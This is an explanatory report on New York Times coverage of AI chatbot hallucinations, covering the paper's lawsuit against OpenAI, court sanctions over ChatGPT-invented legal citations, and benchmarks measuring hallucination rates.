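# New York Times reporting on AI chatbot hallucinations and factual errors

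## What is a chatbot hallucination, and what has The New York Times reported about it?

An AI hallucination is a statement that an AI system presents as fact even though it is false or unsupported by the text the system was working from. The best-known hallucinations come from chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer typed questions in fluent prose. The New York Times has written about them since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The newspaper has also been suing OpenAI since December 2023, initially partly over false statements that the company's models had attributed to the Times.

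For *When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate*, one of the early stories, published on May 1, 2023, New York Times reporters Karen Weise and Cade Metz asked chatbots when the paper had first reported on "artificial intelligence". ChatGPT answered July 10, 1956, and cited an article about a conference at Dartmouth College, headlined "Machines Will Be Capable of Learning, Solving Problems, Scientists Predict". The conference did take place, but ChatGPT had made up the article. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot also cited nonexistent articles, and Bing supplied a realistic-looking address on the Times's website. The paper's coverage of thinking machines goes back to the 1930s, but the phrase "artificial intelligence" first appears in its archive in 1963.

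That question has one right answer, which the Times could check in its own archive. Another example in the same article was harder to check. Asked how James Joyce and Vladimir Lenin first met, ChatGPT said they met in Zurich in 1916, at the Cafe Odéon. The blogger Simanaitis (2023) reproduces the reply in *On Chatbots and Other Hallucinators*. Weise and Metz at first wrote that there was no evidence the two men ever met. About a month later, the Times softened this to an encounter "that has never been confirmed" and widened the next sentence to cover "definitive statements on uncertain history" as well as fabrications. ChatGPT's reply was certainly overconfident, but nobody could show that it was false. Counting hallucinations therefore requires questions with settled answers or a source text to compare against.

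### Why a language model states false things

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text, including books, Wikipedia articles, chat logs and much of the public internet. The New York Times (2023) described the process in the complaint it later filed against OpenAI. During training, software hides words in a passage, has the model predict them, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to bring the predictions closer to the original. When the model is in use, it predicts a likely next word. Given "The New York Times is a ____", an example from Weise and Metz, it might predict "newspaper". The model then adds that word to the text and uses the longer text to predict the next word, without checking whether the resulting sentence is true.

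The Times has described two sources of chatbot falsehoods. The first is the training text. The internet contains a great deal of untrue text, and a model that learned from it will repeat some of it. The second is the prediction itself. In November 2023, Metz's *Chatbots May ‘Hallucinate’ More Often Than Many Realize* gave the example of estimating the chance that the next word is "playwright". The licensed reprint, DT Next's *Beware*, states, "From time to time, they guess incorrectly." Weise and Metz pointed out that even a model trained only on accurate text could produce something inaccurate, because it combines patterns in new ways. In the case of the 1956 headline, the chatbot appears to have combined a real conference, a plausible date and a newspaper's headline style into an article that did not exist.

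This explains why errors should be expected at some rate, but not why a model gets one question wrong and a similar one right. Weise and Metz acknowledged that experts cannot say why a system generates a particular sequence of text at a given moment. The same question, asked twice, can produce two different answers. The account also does not fully explain why a chatbot answers at all when it has no relevant information.

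Scientific American's 2024 article *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* is more helpful on that last point. Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told the magazine that developers build language models to produce an answer every time, even on topics missing from the training data. Amr Awadallah, chief executive of Vectara, a start-up that measures hallucinations, added that models are trained on far more text than they can store. A model therefore keeps a compressed version of the text and fills in what it can't retrieve.

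Researchers already disagreed then about whether developers could ever remove the problem entirely. Three researchers at the National University of Singapore had proved that no language model can learn every computable function, and concluded that every model must hallucinate about some part of the world. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accepted the proof but thought it too broad to be of much use, since models also fail on simple requests that no such theorem makes impossible. His objection seems right for the cases the Times has covered, because finding a date in a newspaper's archive is computationally simple.

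### Errors from memory and departures from a source

Some hallucinations are wrong answers from memory, where the model had only its training to draw on. Others are departures from a source, where someone gave the system a text and the answer does not match it. The Times's complaint has an example of each:

- From memory: asked for an essay on newspaper reports linking orange juice to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a GPT model cited a Times article of January 10, 2020, that the Times never published.
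- From a source: asked for the 15 most heart-healthy foods according to a linked Times article, Bing Chat gave a list on which 12 of the 15, including red wine, appear nowhere in that article.

A plaintiff's lawyers picked these examples, and the orange-juice prompt was worded as if such reports existed, which probably encouraged the chatbot to make up a citation. The examples show what the errors look like, but not how common they are.

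The two kinds of error are checked differently. To find every error a chatbot makes from memory, a tester would need to know the truth about anything a user might ask. "You would have to look at all of the world's information," Simon Hughes, the researcher who led Vectara's project, told Metz. Finding departures from a source requires only the source, so Vectara had chatbots summarize news articles. The result surprised people less familiar with the technology because the chatbots got some facts wrong even though the articles stated them. In DT Next's reprint, Metz says explicitly that these mistakes do not come from untruths elsewhere on the internet; they arise in the summarizing itself.

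The remedies differ too. A chatbot connected to a search engine retrieves documents related to the question, then passes them with the question to the language model, which writes an answer. Engineers call this grounding, and an answer is grounded when the source text or the linked pages fully support it. Retrieval can supply a fact that the model would have gotten wrong, but it also gives the model a source to depart from, as the list of foods shows. A grounded answer can still be false if the web page is mistaken, and adding a correct detail that the page lacks makes an answer ungrounded.

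### How testers count hallucinations

Most of the numbers in the Times's stories come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. The hallucination rate is the share of answers or summaries in a given test that contain a hallucination, and it applies only to that test. In *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse*, Metz and Weise (2025) reported rates of 1% or 2% for some systems and 79% for another. The low rates came from summaries of news articles and the high one from a test of general knowledge, so they are not directly comparable.

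A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". In 2023, Weise and Metz found that the paid version of ChatGPT consistently avoided their question about the first mention of artificial intelligence. They suggested that this might be due to reinforcement learning, a technique in which people rate a chatbot's answers and developers use the ratings to adjust the model.

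Comparing systems is harder when they can decline to answer. Suppose two systems take the same 100-question test. One answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The other gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines to answer the remaining 50. The first system scores higher but makes eight times as many false statements. The second system's error rate also depends on how it is calculated, since 5 errors are 5% of all the questions but 10% of those it answered.

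Researchers often use an AI model to check the answers of other AI models. Vectara did so because it had thousands of summaries to check and saw no other efficient way to do it. But James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Metz that the model doing the checking "could be fooled — or hallucinate itself".

### The stories in order

The paper's interest in the subject is as old as ChatGPT. In December 2022, soon after its release, Metz (2022), in *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?*, was already writing about a "misinformation problem". The main stories since then are these:

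- May 1, 2023, Karen Weise and Cade Metz: chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft invented Times articles when asked about the paper's own history.
- May 2023, Benjamin Weiser: a lawyer suing the airline Avianca had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT made up.
- November 2023, Cade Metz: Vectara estimated that chatbots invent information in 3% to 27% of news summaries, depending on the system.
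- May 2025, Cade Metz and Karen Weise: OpenAI's newest reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, hallucinated more than an older one on the company's own tests.
- April 2026: the Times published a test it had commissioned of AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results.
- May 2026, Benjamin Mullin: a new book about AI and truth contained quotations that AI had invented.

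The book was *The Future of Truth*, by Steven Rosenbaum, who had used ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help research, write and edit it. According to the Miami Herald reprint, *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the Times found more than a half-dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed. One was a remark about language models attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, which she "never said". Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors, took full responsibility and promised corrections.

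Three years earlier, Weise and Metz had quoted a warning about this sort of accident from an OpenAI paper. The researchers argued that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who keep getting right answers stop checking. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, which also discussed Rosenbaum's book in May 2026, similarly argued that newer tools may hallucinate less, but that their mistakes are easier to miss because they are plausible and well phrased.

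### The paper's own interest

The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on December 27, 2023, for using its articles without permission to build their AI products. Both companies deny infringement. The Times published the three 2023 stories before the suit and the three later ones during it.

Metz and Weise disclosed the suit in May 2025. In The Star's licensed reprint, *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse*, the disclosure appears in parentheses well into the article, directly after a hallucination rate for one of OpenAI's models. On its page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI grants that disclosures are common but objects to notes in the middle of stories, which it sees as a platform for the paper's legal arguments. But a note beside the figures it bears on seems more useful to a reader than one at the foot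 of the page. Mullin's report names ChatGPT, but the Miami Herald reprint has no such note.

The suit is mainly about copying, but the original complaint also had a section on hallucinations "Falsely Attributed to The Times". Besides the orange-juice article and the list of foods, the lawyers cited a paragraph that Bing Chat invented for a real Times story about Amazon, including quotations attributed to Moira Forbes, and a set of made-up Covid-19 headlines with dead links. They also cited two office chairs that GPT-4 had added to the recommendations of Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site. They argued that a user who asks what the Times has written should get a link, not an unauthorized copy or a forgery. They used these examples to support a claim of trademark dilution, arguing that the defendants were damaging the Times's reputation for accuracy by putting its name on inaccurate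 writing.

The court let the dilution claim proceed in 2025, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). On June 25, 2026, the Times asked to drop the claim "in the interest of judicial economy", in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). Judge Stein dismissed it in August with prejudice, meaning that the Times cannot bring it again. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on a blog about AI copyright cases, quotes the ruling. OpenAI describes the August order as another sign that the paper's claims do not hold up. For the dilution claim this is misleading, since the Times had already offered to give it up. No judge decided whether the invented articles had harmed the paper's name.

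The remaining dispute is mainly about copyright, and the main question is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. On October 23, 2026, the Times and other news publishers filed a 76-page brief opposing this request, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes. The publishers argue that neither training models on their articles nor using the articles to ground a chatbot's answers is fair use.

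The dispute over grounding bears directly on hallucination because fetching articles is one of the main ways to keep a chatbot from relying on its memory. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, considers training probably fair, but not fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. The United States government is among those who filed in support of OpenAI on training. The court had not yet ruled when Rijo wrote on November 2, 2026.

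## What happened to the lawyers who filed citations invented by ChatGPT?

On June 22, 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on six invented opinions. *Here's What Happens When Your Lawyer Uses ChatGPT* (Weiser, 2023), published in the Times on May 27, brought the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, to wide public attention. Courts have since issued more than 2,300 decisions about AI-invented material, and some of the penalties have been far heavier.

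### From an injured knee to six invented opinions

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, an international treaty, gives passengers two years to sue, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven A. Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's 2020 bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. He had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine".

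*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling, describes Schwartz's prompts. He first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit, and it replied with general statements and no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT made up cases in response, since a language model can produce plausible text whether or not a matching case exists.

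The resulting brief, Weiser wrote, was 10 pages long and cited more than half a dozen decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read the brief for style but had not read any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find seven of the decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find several of them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for another week, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca filed the copies that Schwartz had put together. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) points out that five of the attachments were screenshots of ChatGPT,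 with a button from its interface still visible.

The opinions looked authentic only at a glance. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Its citation number belongs to a different case, and several of the decisions it quotes do not exist either. *Petersen v. Iran Air* confuses the District of Columbia with Washington State and cites itself as precedent. On May 4, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Three weeks later, Schwartz admitted that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

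### What the judge punished

At the hearing on June 8, Schwartz said he "did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases". *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) describes him slumped in his chair before a crowd of nearly 70, and reads mostly as the story of a man fooled by a new technology. Castel was harder on him in his order two weeks later. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, had read Avianca's brief, and understood from the April orders that the court could not find the cases either. Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz still could not imagine, before May 4, that ChatGPT had invented several of them.

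Castel sanctioned the lawyers under Rule 11(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who files a paper in federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented opinion is not existing law, and the duty continues for as long as the lawyer stands by the paper. Because Castel had raised the matter without a request from Avianca, precedent in his circuit required him to find subjective bad faith, which is more than carelessness, and he found it in both men. As an alternative ground, he relied on the court's inherent power to punish abuse of its process. The $5,000 penalty, paid to the court, was joint and several, so each of the three was liable for the whole sum.

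Castel did not punish Schwartz for using ChatGPT. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in a lawyer's use of a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that poor research alone would have been merely unreasonable. He said the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April. After the citations were challenged, LoDuca lied about being on vacation and swore to an affidavit without checking whether it was true. But Castel found that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith when he signed the brief, because he had made no inquiry at all, a failure that would have been the same if a careless person had written it.

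In December 2023 the Times reported a similar filing in the same courthouse. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, was seeking an early end to the court supervision that followed his prison term. His lawyer cited three nonexistent decisions that Cohen had found with Google's Bard. A second lawyer for Cohen told the court she could not verify them. In March 2024 Judge Jesse Furman called the episode embarrassing but imposed no sanction because he found no bad faith.

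### Counting the cases

Stephen Gillers, who teaches legal ethics at New York University, told Weiser and Schweber that the publicity around *Mata* would at least deter others. *Vigilante Lawyers Expose the Rising Tide of A.I. Slop*, Evan Gorelick's Times article of November 7, 2025, quotes him as saying that lawyers everywhere "should be ashamed". The article is about lawyers who hunt for filings with invented citations and publish them. One of them, Robert Freund of Los Angeles, found a motion in a Texas bankruptcy court that cited 32 invented cases. The judge referred its author to the state bar's disciplinary committee and ordered six hours of AI training. In the passages that Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings* reproduces, Freund argues that penalties are not deterring anyone, since the filings keep coming.

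Freund passed the Texas motion to a database that Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris, had started in April 2025. It held 149 cases that June and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The Times reported two totals in between, 509 in Gorelick's article and more than 590 on November 25 in a story that Currier (2025) excerpts. The total passed 900 in early 2026 and reached 1,455 by May 17, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Robert (2026) reported the latest figure, 2,334, on November 23 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

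Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database on October 12, 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%).

The number of new cases per quarter has been falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider the overall number of cases large. But part of the fall may be due to delays in cases reaching him. The four quarters add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for earlier years, although the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Most of the difference must be older decisions that reached Charlotin late, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

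These figures count decisions in which a court noticed a problem and wrote about it. They aren't error rates, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If AI-assisted filings triple while the share with invented citations falls by a third, the number of bad filings still doubles. Use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has also grown. Freund and his colleagues set alerts for phrases such as "nonexistent cases", and Charlotin did not start collecting decisions until April 2025.

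eDiscovery Today objects that better detection should also have turned up a backlog from 2023 and 2024, and it has not. Vaquill AI found only 4 and 14 American entries involving lawyers for those years, then 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. This is good evidence that more bad filings reached the courts. It cannot show whether each AI-assisted filing became more or less likely to contain one, and it says nothing about fakes that no judge identified at the time.

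Measuring how often a model hallucinates requires a test with a known number of answers. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of the time in a test on legal citations, reversing some earlier improvement. Newer models also put more citations into each document and cite less familiar cases, which take longer to check. The GPT-5.1 result fits poorly with Charlotin's explanation for the decline, although OpenAI has released several newer models since.

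### Who the lawyers are, and what they said

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, reviewed 114 American cases from the database, all with a lawyer at fault or under suspicion. They involved 129 firms and offices, of which half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The filings came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defense in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

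Pfefferkorn notes that small practices dominate the American legal profession. Without knowing their share of all filings, readers cannot tell from the 90% figure whether small firms err more often than large ones. The sample also included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan.

When judges asked for an explanation, lawyers most often blamed an assistant, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Others cited a three-day deadline, a spouse's death, vertigo, malware, or an internet connection that failed as midnight approached. In many of these accounts, as in LoDuca's, someone else drafted the document and the lawyer who signed it did not check the cases.

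A Louisiana lawyer's excuse was that she had checked her citations with an AI-assisted version of Westlaw, the standard legal database, and had not known that it could be wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of queries.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

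In late May 2026 the Times reported on people who use AI to write their own lawsuits. Gizmodo's *Random People Armed with AI and No Lawyer* summarizes the article, in which Patrick J. Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, called the flood of filings "an existential threat to the federal courts". The article drew on *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a study by two economists, Shah and Levy (2026).

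The researchers matched more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' suits, with 46 million docket entries, the items in a court's log of each case. People without lawyers had long brought about 11% of cases, but in fiscal 2025 they brought 16.8%. The increase was mostly in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, where a chatbot would help most. The number of docket entries in the first 180 days of self-represented cases rose by an average of 64% per court.

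Shah and Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen documents through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 1% of the documents from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study cannot prove AI caused the increase. The increase looks solid. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) used about 2.8 million filings and found nearly the same change, from 11.33% to 16.94%, even after adjusting for existing trends. The cause is less certain. The Decoder reports that self-represented filings nearly doubled from their earlier average, to 41,490 in fiscal 2025. At 18%, the AI share is too small for AI to have written all the additional complaints. People may have asked a chatbot for advice and written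 the complaints themselves, or the detector may have missed text that they edited.

Neither study measured hallucinations. A complaint written with AI may cite only real cases, and a judge quoted by The Executive Brief finds some of these filings easier to follow than what the same people would have written alone. Cohen-Sasson found that the complaints flagged as AI-written contain more citations, and courts have to check each one. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said that self-represented litigants still very rarely win.

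### Sanctions and rules in 2026

Most fines are still about the size of the one in *Mata*. In Vaquill AI's count, the median for American lawyers ordered to pay was $3,000. The largest amount was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where lawyers had deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the legal claims that relied on them. The large sums come mostly from opponents' legal fees, which Avianca never requested in *Mata*. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that caught them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that an Alabama lawyer owed more than $55,000 and that the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practice.

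Fake citations can also hurt a lawyer's clients. In February, Judge Katherine Polk Failla of New York ended a case because the lawyer, Steven Feldman, kept answering her requests for corrections with more fake citations, according to Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026). New York state judges have been more lenient with people who don't have lawyers and have not imposed large fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

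Appeals courts have followed Castel in weighing what a lawyer does once someone questions the citations. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and indicated that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had answered more frankly. In June, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It also suggested that prompt disclosure might have reduced the penalty.

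Courts disagree about whether they need new rules. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI, but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit required certification only from the firm it had sanctioned, for two years. A 2026 amendment to one state's court rules, No. SC2026-0673, quoted by UNC Law Library, requires verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited", without addressing AI use.

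A rule about the citations themselves also applies when nobody can establish where a fake one came from. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding how the citations had got there. A commercial tracker of AI failures still listed the case as an AI incident.

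## How often do chatbots make errors when they have a source text?

The Times has published two measurements, with very different results. In November 2023, the start-up Vectara reported error rates of 3% to 27% for chatbots' news summaries. In April 2026, another start-up, Oumi, found that 9% of Google's AI Overviews gave a wrong answer, and that more than half of the correct ones contained something the linked sources did not support. Both companies used AI models to assess the responses, and both sell technology for detecting hallucinations.

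### Vectara's test of news summaries

DT Next's reprint of the 2023 article gives hallucination rates of about 3% for OpenAI's systems, about 5% for Meta's, above 8% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 27% for Google's Palm chat. The figures come from Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), which covers twelve models. These include a second Google model, plain Palm, which scored 12.1% and which the article omits.

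Vectara gave each model 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and Daily Mail articles, and told it to summarize each one using only the text provided. Some models refused harmless articles containing words that set off their content filters, so Vectara compared the models only on the 831 documents that all of them had summarized. Its Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) then scored each summary for consistency with its source.

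A rate of 3% means about 25 flagged summaries out of 831. The half-point gap between GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 is about four summaries, too few to rank them. Palm chat had about 200 more flagged summaries than GPT-4, a gap too large to be chance. Length may explain part of that gap, because longer summaries leave more room for additions. Palm chat's summaries averaged 221 words and GPT-4's 81, while the median article had about 217, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

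A model could get a perfect score on this test by copying a sentence from each article. Vectara quickly conceded this in a reply posted on its page by mid-November 2023, explaining that the test measured consistency with the source and not the quality of the summary. The Prompt's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a newsletter item, makes the same objection and adds that the test may penalize models that paraphrase more. Vectara later replied that a model that merely copied would do badly at every other task, and advised against relying on the hallucination rate alone.

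The objection is right about what the score means, but it probably does not explain the 2023 ranking. Plain Palm's summaries averaged only 36 words, yet it had the second-highest error rate, so saying very little was not enough to do well. The table does not show how much of each summary the models copied, so cautious wording may still partly explain some of the better scores.

### How reliable was the judge?

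James Zou's warning that the judge could also make mistakes has turned out to matter more. The Times described the judge as another large language model, but the original HHEM was small, with 184 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the smallest Llama 2 model it graded. Vectara trained HHEM for this one task and argued that it could stand in for people as long as its judgments closely matched theirs.

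Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, compared HHEM's ratings with human labels. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad summaries correctly flagged and the share of good ones correctly passed, so guessing scores 50%. The original HHEM scored 78.9% when rating whole summaries from models that predate ChatGPT. It scored 53.4% on a newer collection, with responses from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, which are largely the models Vectara graded in 2023. Its score rose to 66.2% when the researchers first split each summary into separate claims.

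HHEM, the judge behind the Times's figures, was probably little better than chance on the kind of text it was grading. If it performed that badly on Vectara's documents, the published rates for the best models were too low. HHEM flagged only 3% of GPT-4's summaries, so at most 3% were false alarms. A judge with so few false alarms can only score near 50% by missing most of the real hallucinations.

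*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested automated judges on harder cases. The researchers took summaries by ten models from Vectara's leaderboard, picked articles on which five automated judges often disagreed, and had people label 660 of the summaries. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, and three versions of HHEM scored between 49% and 56%. These figures understate how well the judges do in general, because the researchers deliberately left out the easy cases.

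The ranking based on human labels largely matched Vectara's. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B came first, second and third on both lists, and the other models placed similarly. The order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

People also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Most of FaithBench's 11 annotators specialized in detecting hallucinations, yet in the first round their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It improved a good deal after they discussed the cases. One difficulty was the benign hallucination, a detail absent from the source but true or reasonable. The Prompt gives the example of a summary saying "Madrid, capital of Spain" when the article says only "Madrid".

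Counting these details as errors can change a model's rank. In FaithBench, the worst fault in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries was a benign hallucination. Claude ranked fourth of the ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only clearly unwanted hallucinations, and tied for seventh when they counted everything. Readers might welcome the extra details in a news summary but would not want them in a summary of a contract.

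### New judges and a harder test

Vectara has since replaced the original HHEM, and the old scores changed with it. By April 2025, Vectara was using HHEM-2.1, which gave several of the 2023 models very different rates:

| Model | Rate in November 2023 | Rate in April 2025 | Average summary length, both dates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 81.1 words |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% | 84.1 words |
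| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% | 84.9 words |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 119.9 words |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% | 87.5 words |

The average summary lengths match to a tenth of a word, so Vectara almost certainly regraded the same summaries. Claude 2's error rate went from about three times GPT-4's to almost ten times without GPT-4 improving or Claude 2 getting worse.

This makes it misleading to compare figures from different years. The best model in April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a rate of 0.7%, which looks like a drop of more than three-quarters from the 3% that the Times reported for OpenAI. When HHEM-2.1 grades both models, OpenAI's rate is 1.8%, so the improvement is smaller but still clear. Vectara's own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fourth with 0.9%, on a test that Vectara designed and graded.

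Tamber and colleagues built another judge, FaithJudge, which gives much higher error rates. It shows an AI model how people labeled other summaries of the same article, then asks the model to grade a new one. Its best version reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 15.85%, compared with 1.5% on the April 2025 leaderboard. The test material also differs, so the change of judge does not explain the whole tenfold gap.

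By late 2025 the leading models had similar scores at the top of the old test, and Vectara introduced a harder one that November. It has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). About half are complex texts, such as a passage from an electronic device's reference manual, and the subjects include law, medicine and finance. Under the new prompt, models must not infer anything and must keep each summary within 20% of the article's length. HHEM still scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

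The lowest rate at launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. These rates are higher than the old ones mainly because the task is harder. Hallucinations were more common in summaries of long and complex articles.

Vectara also now calculates each model's rate on the articles that the model agreed to summarize, instead of on a shared set. A model could lower its rate by declining the hardest articles, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarized and left models below 95% out of its main chart. Vectara does not publish the articles, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them but prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's verdicts.

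### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

Vectara has long argued that summarization tests also indicate how accurate AI search is "when provided with accurate search results" (*Cut the Bull…. Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*). But Google's AI Overviews have to work with whatever the search returns, accurate or not.

The Times asked Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Star's reprint of the Times's April 2026 article, reports that Oumi analyzed 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions. Oumi repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions with one checkable answer each.

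According to Oumi's post, a program typed each question into Google, expanded the AI Overview and took a screenshot, which another model converted to text. If no Overview appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It also downloaded the linked pages and extracted the passages that Google's links pointed to.

Two AI judges then graded the results. GPT-5 compared each answer with the one in SimpleQA, although Oumi's post elsewhere calls this judge GPT-4. HallOumi++, an unreleased Oumi model, checked whether the linked passages supported every sentence in the Overview.

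Oumi also checked 25 correct Overviews by hand and found that its own judge had made no false positive judgments and about 3% false negatives. This is weak evidence, because a judge that wrongly flagged one Overview in ten would still have about a 7% chance of making no such mistakes on 25. Oumi gives no error rate for the judge that assessed correctness.

The share of correct answers rose from 85% in October to 91% in February. It is unclear how many Overviews these percentages cover, because Oumi analyzed only those for which it could locate the passage each link led to. But even if just 1,000 remained, a rise of six percentage points would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

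In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search. The Times calls these results similar to Oumi's, but the error rate is three times Oumi's. If the two sets of questions were about equally hard, searching the web removed roughly two-thirds of the errors.

### Google's objections

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the Times that the study "has serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for.

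Oumi replied that Google prefers its own version of the benchmark, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions, and that Gemini models score within about 3% on the two versions. This only partly answers the first objection, because if that means three percentage points, the difference could be as much as a third of a 9% error rate. The reply doesn't address the second objection, because Google's version consists of questions from the same benchmark.

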